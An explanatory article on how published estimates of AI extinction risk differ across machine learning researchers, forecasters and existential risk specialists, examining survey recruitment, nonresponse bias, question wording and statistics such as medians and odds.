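# How estimates of AI risk differ by experts' discipline and by how they were recruited

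## The published numbers and the groups they come from

Estimates of AI risk are probabilities that people assign to AI causing a global disaster, usually human extinction or the death of a large part of humanity. Researchers gather them by elicitation, a structured procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as numbers. Well-known people also volunteer estimates in interviews and posts, usually under the name p(doom), for "probability of doom". No AI catastrophe has happened, so the estimates rest on judgement rather than a rate calculated from past cases. Published figures range from well under 1% to 25% or more, and forecasts of when AI will do most human work as well as people do differ by decades. The answers differ partly by respondents' profession, and may also differ by how researchers recruited them.

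On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By 10 September his post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) collected his colleagues' replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

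Hubinger used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, but the 10% estimate was his own. Coverage blurred this distinction and, in effect, presented the views of a few people at one company as those of a field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of extinction, and gave the odds as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, attributed the warning to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". In Britain, Gaydio reported that the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

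Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risks first, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Hubinger's estimate represented everyone's view, though it does not contradict the estimate itself, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

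Some estimates also changed when they were repeated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Even an organization that specializes in studying forecasting made this mistake, so it is presumably easy to make.

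Shendruk mainly objected to the number itself, which she called "a hunch with a percent sign". A forecast of rain rests on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data. Estimates of AI extinction have no such basis, and in her view averaging many baseless numbers yields another baseless number. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, drew on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. This method doesn't work for a prediction that everyone will die. Harford saw more value in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which survivors could check, and he doubted that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates was a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulation.

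Both critics are right that nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction against a record, but that doesn't make the numbers noise.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that specialists were more pessimistic than generalist forecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates. If the estimates were only random guesses, large groups answering the same question would arrive at much the same median. Even if the estimates are poor evidence about the future, they may be good evidence about the people who make them.

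### Four headline figures

The figures below are medians, the middle answer in each group. The first two come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran in 2022. The third comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and the fourth from a survey of people at a 2026 summit on existential risk. Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions.

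| Group | Year | Median | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 0.4% | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 3% | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Authors at AI conferences | 2023 | 5% | Extinction caused by AI, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated |
| Existential risk specialists | 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no cause specified | Before 2100 |

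These groups answered three different questions, and only the two tournament groups answered the same one. Disempowerment means a lasting loss of human control over the future, which people could survive. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and survivable disempowerment another 20% would answer 5% in the tournament and 25% at the summit. The summit's organisers also did not specify a cause, so an attendee could count a nuclear war that had little to do with AI.

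### Who gets into a survey

A sampling frame is the list of people a study could have invited. For ESPAI, the list consisted of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the venues did not include the main conferences on AI and ethics. A researcher who publishes only at those conferences cannot affect the result.

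The recruitment source is how a study finds its respondents, such as through a conference's author list, a summit's guest list, referrals from colleagues, or a forecasting company's roster. Recruitment also matters outside surveys. Later in September 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video testimonials from current and former AI company staff. In one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Worried insiders had created the project to reach the public, so the proportion of worried people in the videos is a poor estimate of the proportion at DeepMind.

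Self-selection is the tendency of people with particular views to enter a field, accept an invitation or finish a survey. It starts before any survey is sent. A person who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to build a career on making it safe, and so will probably not be invited to an existential risk summit. Self-selection can also lower a group's average when very worried people leave, as Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic.

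Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who were invited but didn't answer. ESPAI's organisers invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 2,778 responded, roughly one in seven. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Mitchell didn't respond because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. Dietterich's refusal is the greater concern for the survey because his reason was related to its subject.

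Half of those who answered, about 1,390 people, gave a probability of 5% or more. The share of the whole list who would give at least 5% could therefore range from 7%, if none of the researchers who didn't answer would have done so, to 93%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are very implausible, but the response rate alone is not enough to determine where the true share lies between them.

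### Medians, orders of magnitude and odds

Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. Their median is 2%. Their mean is almost 20%, which is not close to anyone's answer, and nearly all of it comes from the 90% answer. Risk survey answers tend to be skewed this way because they cannot fall below zero but can be far above the median. At the 2026 summit, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

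The median also has a weakness, because it can stay the same when one person's estimate changes greatly. If the fifth person moved from 90% to 6%, the median would still be 2%, even though the group's most alarmed member had become much less worried. Good studies therefore report both the mean and the median, and a wide gap between them is a sign that a minority gave very high estimates.

The superforecasters' estimate was 0.4%, the tournament AI experts' was 3%, and the summit's was 25%. In percentage points, the second gap (22) is more than eight times as large as the first (2.6). As ratios, the two gaps are nearly equal, at about 7.5 and 8.3. Ratios are often the better guide for comparing small probabilities, because someone who moves from 0.4% to 3% has changed their mind a great deal. The full range, from 0.4% to 25%, is a factor of about 60, or a little under two orders of magnitude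 (factors of ten).

Ratios of probabilities break down near the top of the scale, where 50% can only double. Odds avoid this. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 25% gives odds of 1 to 3, and 0.4% gives odds of 1 to 249. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by equal amounts. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 10, and going from 1% to 10% or from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, so all three steps are about the same size in log odds. Odds and probabilities are almost equal for the small probabilities in most of these surveys, so the choice between them matters mainly for respondents with high estimates, such as the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate of 99.99% appears in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

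### Why two figures can differ

Five things can separate one published figure from another: the respondents' discipline, their recruitment, the wording of the question, the date and chance.

The wording of a question can by itself change estimates a great deal. In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. That study set the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In May and June FRI asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, about an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population, upwards of 800 million people. The experts gave it a 0.3% chance by 2030. The respondents also differed, but the answers would not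 be expected to match when one death threshold was some 800 times the other.

The dates of the estimates matter because AI keeps changing. The tournament behind the first two rows of the table ended in October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The summit's attendees answered in February 2026, after more than three years of rapid progress. The tournament had 169 participants and the 2023 survey of conference authors had 2,778, although Shendruk, who quotes from that survey, wrote in the same article that nothing since 2022 had matched the tournament's scale.

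Chance affects which individuals end up in a sample, and it matters most when the sample is small. If 59 people are drawn at random from a large population and their answers are ranked, the usual 95% interval for the population's median runs from about the 22nd answer to the 38th. When opinions are as scattered as they are on AI risk, those two answers can be far apart. With 2,778 people, the interval covers only the middle 4% of the answers. A large sample gives a more precise estimate for whatever population the recruitment reached, but it doesn't correct for self-selection or nonresponse.

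Discipline and recruitment are the hardest pair of factors to separate, because studies usually recruit different disciplines in different ways. Researchers find alignment specialists through the alignment community's summits, organisations and member referrals, and they find economists through lists of highly cited authors. Because the two factors vary together, a comparison of these groups cannot show which one accounts for a difference in their estimates, a problem statisticians call confounding.

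Suppose alignment specialists recruited at a summit answer 25% and economists recruited from a citation list answer 2%. The specialists may have learned something from years of studying how AI systems fail that economists don't know, or the economists may know something about how slowly technologies spread. The gap might also come from recruitment, if the summit's guest list gathered the most worried people in alignment and an equally selective list of economists would have produced a number just as high. Because the two figures are consistent with either explanation, someone would have to recruit alignment researchers from a citation list, or economists from the summit, and ask them the same question in the same month to distinguish the effect of discipline from that of recruitment.

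## Surveys of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed machine learning researchers for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led every round. The respondents understand the technology well, but as far as the organisers know, they have no unusual skill at forecasting.

For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people and wrote to all of them. Of the 18,459 people whose invitations did not bounce, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. One paper in 2022 was enough to get onto the list, and half the respondents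 had spent five years or less in their area of AI.

The recruitment design was about as good as an email survey of busy people allows. The organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, saw a substantially higher response in the paid group, and then extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, so the money gave people with no interest in AI's long-term future a reason to answer. The invitation described the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting only people who cared about risk.

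Each respondent got a random selection of the questions, so only 1,321 people answered the best-known question about extinction, while most of the others got a variant of it. About 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it, so some readers are mistaken in taking the smaller number as a sign that people skipped the question.

### Results from 2016 to 2023

In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer in 2023 was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Two variants of the question had medians of 5% and 10%.

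Almost all respondents also answered a second question, in which they were to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave the worst outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 38% of them gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

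About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Optimism about AI and serious concern about disaster therefore overlapped in many of the same people.

| Round | Where the authors had published | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median for an extremely bad outcome | Median (and mean) for extinction or disempowerment |
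|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2061 | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2060 | 5% | 5% (15.7%) |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2047 | 5% | 5% (16.2%) |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030. To get the dates in the table, Grace and her team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. The 2047 date therefore comes from the average curve, and perhaps no respondent would have named that year. It also depends heavily on the question, since the date was 2116 for respondents who considered the automation of every occupation instead of every task.

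The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The larger change does not seem to be due to the 2023 survey recruiting from a wider list of publication venues, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

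Risk estimates did not rise, even though respondents thought they had thirteen fewer years to prepare. On the five-outcome question, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean on the extinction question barely changed, but only 149 people had answered that version in 2022, so the comparison has a sampling error of nearly four points either way. Respondents who had used ChatGPT may have found it less frightening than the AI they had imagined, but the survey doesn't show whether this explains the results.

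The constant 5% median is weak evidence that opinion stood still, because respondents favour round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%.

These answers are all more than three years old. In October 2025 Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which asked 241 AI models the extinction question, still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 for the views of human researchers. Forecasts moved by thirteen years in fourteen months, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what the same people believe today.

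### Differences among the respondents

Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5% on the extinction question, but answers differed by region. The median was 10% among respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. The Asian group also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. On the five-outcome question, however, the Asian and North American groups both gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. The Asian group's median for an extremely good outcome was higher, at 15% against 10%.

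Seniority is a common worry about ESPAI, because a list of conference authors includes a great many people near the start of their careers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the share of each group that put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome:

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
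| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 5 years in the field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in the field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in the field | 48.0% |

AI Impacts concluded that seniority had little effect. That is fair when seniority is measured by citations, but the share of researchers who gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction fell steadily with years in the field, by almost ten percentage points. Among those with twenty years' experience, it was still nearly half. Veterans may have learned from earlier waves of excitement about AI that came to nothing, or newcomers may have entered the field when talk of extinction was already common.

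Grace and her team also asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median answer to the extinction question was 9% among people who had thought about this "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about it more.

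The same paper's figures for another question are inconsistent. It reports that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little, which would be a much wider gap. But it also reports the first group's median on that question as 5%, which is impossible if 71% answered above 10%, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. The 9% and 5% medians come from a different question and don't have this problem.

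Subgroups' estimates differ by at most about a factor of two, which is small compared with the disagreement among individuals. Knowing where a respondent works or studied therefore does not help much in predicting that person's estimate.

### Whether worried researchers answer more often

ESPAI's results may be affected by nonresponse bias, because 85% of the people invited did not respond. People who fear AI may be more likely to answer, in which case the 5% median would overstate concern in the field.

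A small difference in response rates could move the median. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. The survey would have produced the same figure if exactly half of all 18,459 researchers held that view, but they responded at a rate of about 17.4% and the others at about 12.7%. With any larger difference, the true median would be below 5%.

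The large worried minority is much harder to explain by who chose to respond. If only one in ten researchers would give at least 10%, rather than the 38% in the survey, about 57% of them would have had to respond, compared with about 10% of everyone else. Few email surveys get a 57% response rate from any group.

The organisers looked for signs of bias by comparing random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't, using public information about their careers. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia. An earlier survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found that respondents were more often academics and scored lower on a measure of productivity and citations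 than non-respondents.

These gaps probably don't inflate the risk estimate by much. Industry and academia had the same median, and more answers from Asia would, if anything, have raised the result. However, public CVs don't show what researchers think about extinction, so the comparison can't determine whether those views affected who answered the survey.

Grace's October 2025 reply therefore also relied on other evidence. She argued that most recipients could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. The word "extinction" first appeared on the third page, and only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which makes it unlikely that many sceptics quit in disgust. In 2022 she had also tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research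 Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. The logos made no systematic difference to the response, though this was not a careful experiment.

Grace conceded that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. She thought there were too few of them to matter, since only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought.

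Her best evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale, who had thought about the subject little or very little. Their median was still 5%, though some could not remember thinking about it at all. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of fear of AI, so an excess of worried volunteers cannot explain the 5%. But if people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as the whole sample, the 5% may have little to do with their expertise in machine learning.

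The survey also leaves out sceptics who have thought hard about AI risk and decline to take part because of their views, such as Thomas Dietterich, whose refusal Scientific American reported. In 2024 the organisers invited people who didn't want to take part to say why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. From this AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents had stayed away for such reasons, which Grace considered too high. Even if 10% were right and all of those people would have answered below 5%, the share of the whole list giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would fall only from 58% to 53%, assuming the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents.

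Some critics have pointed to the survey's funding as a possible source of bias. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that also funds work on AI safety, paid for the 2023 round. Grace replied that much of the money went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias if the aim were to create such bias to please a funder.

On balance, the charge does not explain most of the concern in ESPAI, but it does make the exact median doubtful. A true median of 3% would fit the evidence about as well as 5%.

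### The University College London survey

A team at University College London asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK gives the results for 3,718 answers from people in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries. The team sorted the answers by hand, with one person doing most of the sorting. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was outside the top ten at 3.4%, and the proportion was about the same in industry and academia.

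The categories affect how small the concern looks. A separate category for alignment and control, which covers whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, got 4.0% of answers. The development of superintelligent or sentient systems got 2.0%, and a loss of human agency got 1.0%. Someone who fears that an uncontrollable AI will end humanity could have been counted in any of these, depending on their wording. The percentages in the full list add up to well over 100%, so an answer could fall under several categories, and adding these four together could count some answers more than once. Even if the sum of about 10% were accurate, the great majority would be worried about something else.

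These findings are consistent with a 5% median, because the UCL survey recorded only each respondent's top worry. Even if every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5%, none of them might name it as their top worry. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 86% of respondents said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

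The UCL figure is better evidence against a different claim, that extinction preoccupies the typical AI researcher. ESPAI is also evidence against that claim. When Grace and her team asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many researchers evidently think outsiders worry for the wrong reasons, whatever probability of extinction they themselves would give.

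The UCL survey is larger than ESPAI but had a lower response rate, which AI Impacts put at 4%, against ESPAI's 15%. AI Impacts also criticised the lack of transparency in how the survey population was chosen and the apparent exclusion of 20% of completed questionnaires. Grace has an interest in the comparison because she runs ESPAI. Still, a 4% response rate leaves more doubt about who answered than a 15% rate does, and self-selection could bias the results in either direction. Academics with strong views about the harms of today's AI, for example, might be especially keen to answer an open question about their worries.

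Tech Brew (2025) reported another result from what appears to be the same survey. Researchers were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks if they believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that does most human work as well as people do, was inevitable. People who take advanced AI seriously therefore do not all fear it, and an early timeline is a poor indicator of how risky someone thinks AI is.

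### Slowing or stopping development

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. The article presented this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

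For comparison, Grace and her team asked 675 ESPAI respondents in 2023 what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. On the face of it, support for slowing down has risen from about a third of researchers to a majority in three years.

That may be what happened, and three years of rapid progress could plausibly have caused it. But we can't tell how large the change was without knowing whom the newer survey invited and what share of them responded. The surveys also asked different questions. A researcher who wants a handful of companies to slow down at the frontier but hopes for faster progress in AI for medicine would count as a supporter of slowing in one survey and possibly not in the other.

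Preferences about the pace of AI development also can't be read as estimates of extinction risk. Someone might want to slow down because they see a 2% chance of extinction, or only because they worry about unemployment. Researchers were already uneasy before 2026. In 2023, 70% of ESPAI's respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

### Interviews at AI companies and universities

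Surveys on this scale show little about why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. The interviews covered whether AI would come to do AI research itself and whether this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster until people are no longer needed in the process.

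The interviewers invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Some of those contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Eleven participants worked or had worked at what the study counts as a frontier company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and the rest of industry.

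Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence of the proportion among AI researchers in general because of how the interviewers found participants. People who have written about intelligence explosions, whether for or against the idea, already think the subject deserves attention.

Researchers at frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected serious obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more sceptical about explosive growth. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company scientist expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe.

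Participants who worked at companies said that they regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues and that their leaders encouraged it. One doctoral student said that raising the subject in universities meant "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor called scepticism part of academic culture. Such pressures could affect what people believe and, even with a promise of anonymity, what they say in an interview.

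This seems to conflict with ESPAI, in which industry and academia had the same 5% median. But the two studies defined industry differently. ESPAI's industry group includes anyone at a company who had published at one of six venues, and most such companies are far from the frontier. The questions also differed, and how fast a person expects AI to progress doesn't determine whether they expect it to go well or end in disaster. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents were divided on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct: 29% thought it likely or quite likely, 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, and 24% thought the chances were about even.

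Company researchers and professors of machine learning belong to the same discipline, so if they disagree about explosive growth, a difference in training is unlikely to be the main reason. In the interviews, one company veteran attributed the disagreement to direct experience, having watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong inside the lab. Others pointed to self-selection, because "deep believers" often leave universities to join frontier companies. Sceptics added that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate.

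People who have left the companies offer a way to compare these explanations, because they saw the same progress from inside but no longer work there. Field and colleagues found mixed views on the path to automation among former employees, but their sample included only four.

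## Surveys of alignment and existential risk specialists

People who work on AI alignment or existential risk usually give much higher estimates of AI risk than the typical machine learning researcher. They are also harder to sample, because there is no list of them comparable to the conference proceedings that ESPAI used. Survey organisers have instead invited the attendees of an event or the staff of a few organisations they already knew.

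### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports a movement for doing good as effectively as possible, runs the Summit on Existential Security for leading figures in existential risk work. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees for their estimates, and 59 people allowed them to publish the answers.

The 59 respondents gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer, 5%, was also the median answer among the authors surveyed in ESPAI.

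The 25% covers every cause, not only AI. One attendee thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and attributed most of their probability to knock-on effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. A person's estimate for AI alone can't exceed their total, so the group's median for AI alone would be at most 25%. It is probably close to 25%, given how much of these people's work is about AI, but the survey doesn't show how close.

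Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed control to AI successors that kept many human values. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

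Some of the 25% may reflect fear of what people will do with AI rather than fear of a rogue AI. When the organisers asked where the field should put more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. The average answer on takeover by misaligned AI leaned slightly towards less work, almost entirely because of the people who expected AGI later. These preferences aren't estimates of risk, since an attendee may think that misaligned AI already gets enough resources.

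The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers had adopted it. The median attendee gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Among the 48 who answered a further question, the median date for a 25% chance was 2030. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

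### Two earlier surveys of specialists

Two surveys published in 2021 were specifically about AI. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran one of them in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at about a dozen organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which they defined as extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

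*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a survey from May 2021. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts distributed it at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. About 117 people received it and 44 answered.

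Bensinger asked two questions about how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. One was about a loss caused by too little technical safety research, and the other was about a loss caused by misalignment, meaning that AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

| Survey | Answers | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
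| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Drastic loss of future value from too little safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Drastic loss of future value from misalignment | 30% | 40% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The gap between the 10% and the 30% is odd. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett counted wars and deliberate misuse as well as misalignment, so their respondents should, if anything, have given the higher estimate.

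Differences between organisations explain some of the gap between the two surveys. On Bensinger's misalignment question, the five people who said they worked at MIRI had a median of 70%, while those at OpenAI had a median of 26%. MIRI supplied five of the 27 respondents who named an employer in his survey, but only one of 43 in the other. The median is still 26% after excluding MIRI and everyone who named no employer, so MIRI respondents can't account for the whole gap.

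The answer format may have mattered too. Bensinger let respondents write any number, while Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Respondents could have taken this to mean that low answers were normal. However, some of Bensinger's respondents had probably followed an online argument in which he defended high estimates, and he warned that this might have influenced them.

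His wording was also open to interpretation. One respondent asked whether a great future would count as a drastic loss if it could have been far greater. Another answered 50% on misalignment but said the figure was more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. One person's answer could therefore differ more than threefold depending on how they read the question. Two surveys of much the same small field, nine months apart, also had medians that differed by a factor of three. A gap of that size between specialists and another group could come from survey design alone.

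Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) reported that individual specialists' estimates in the Carlier, Clarke and Schuett survey ranged from 0.1% to 100%. It also gave medians for two variants of the question, about 5% for a catastrophe within 50 years and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. People in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried somewhat more about failing to solve hard technical problems. These differences were roughly 10% against 15%, so they explain little of the range in individual estimates.

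Bensinger had overestimated how much his colleagues agreed with him. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his survey's question about safety research. Of the 19 survey respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. The sample was small, and Bensinger pointed out that views may have shifted in the four years between the prediction and the survey. But he knew the field well, and he published a prediction that the data didn't support, which is a reason to trust the survey more.

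### Who becomes a specialist, and who gets invited

Self-selection is the simplest explanation for the high estimates. If people join the field because they already think the risk is high, their average estimate would be high even if they had learned nothing about the size of the risk from their research.

The way specialists are invited to surveys also narrows the sample. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Survey organisers who recruit through that ecosystem will tend to reach people who have read the same things and worked in the same offices.

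The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made this complaint about the 2026 summit. He wrote that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment" with one social cluster, centred on effective altruism and two shared workplaces, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. In his account, the organisers invited people partly for agreeing with this cluster, gave them memos by some of its most central members, polled them, and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

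Ollie Rodriguez, replying for the organisers, accepted that the description of the group was fair for an event focused on existential risk but thought Kulveit overstated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The memos mostly concern what the field should prioritize. They are less likely to have influenced the 25% figure, because most attendees must have had a view on existential risk long before February.

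Another critic thought Rodriguez had missed the point, because several other groups also care about existential risk. The critic listed MIRI, PauseAI campaigners, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and a cluster around Anthropic. One attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented at the summit.

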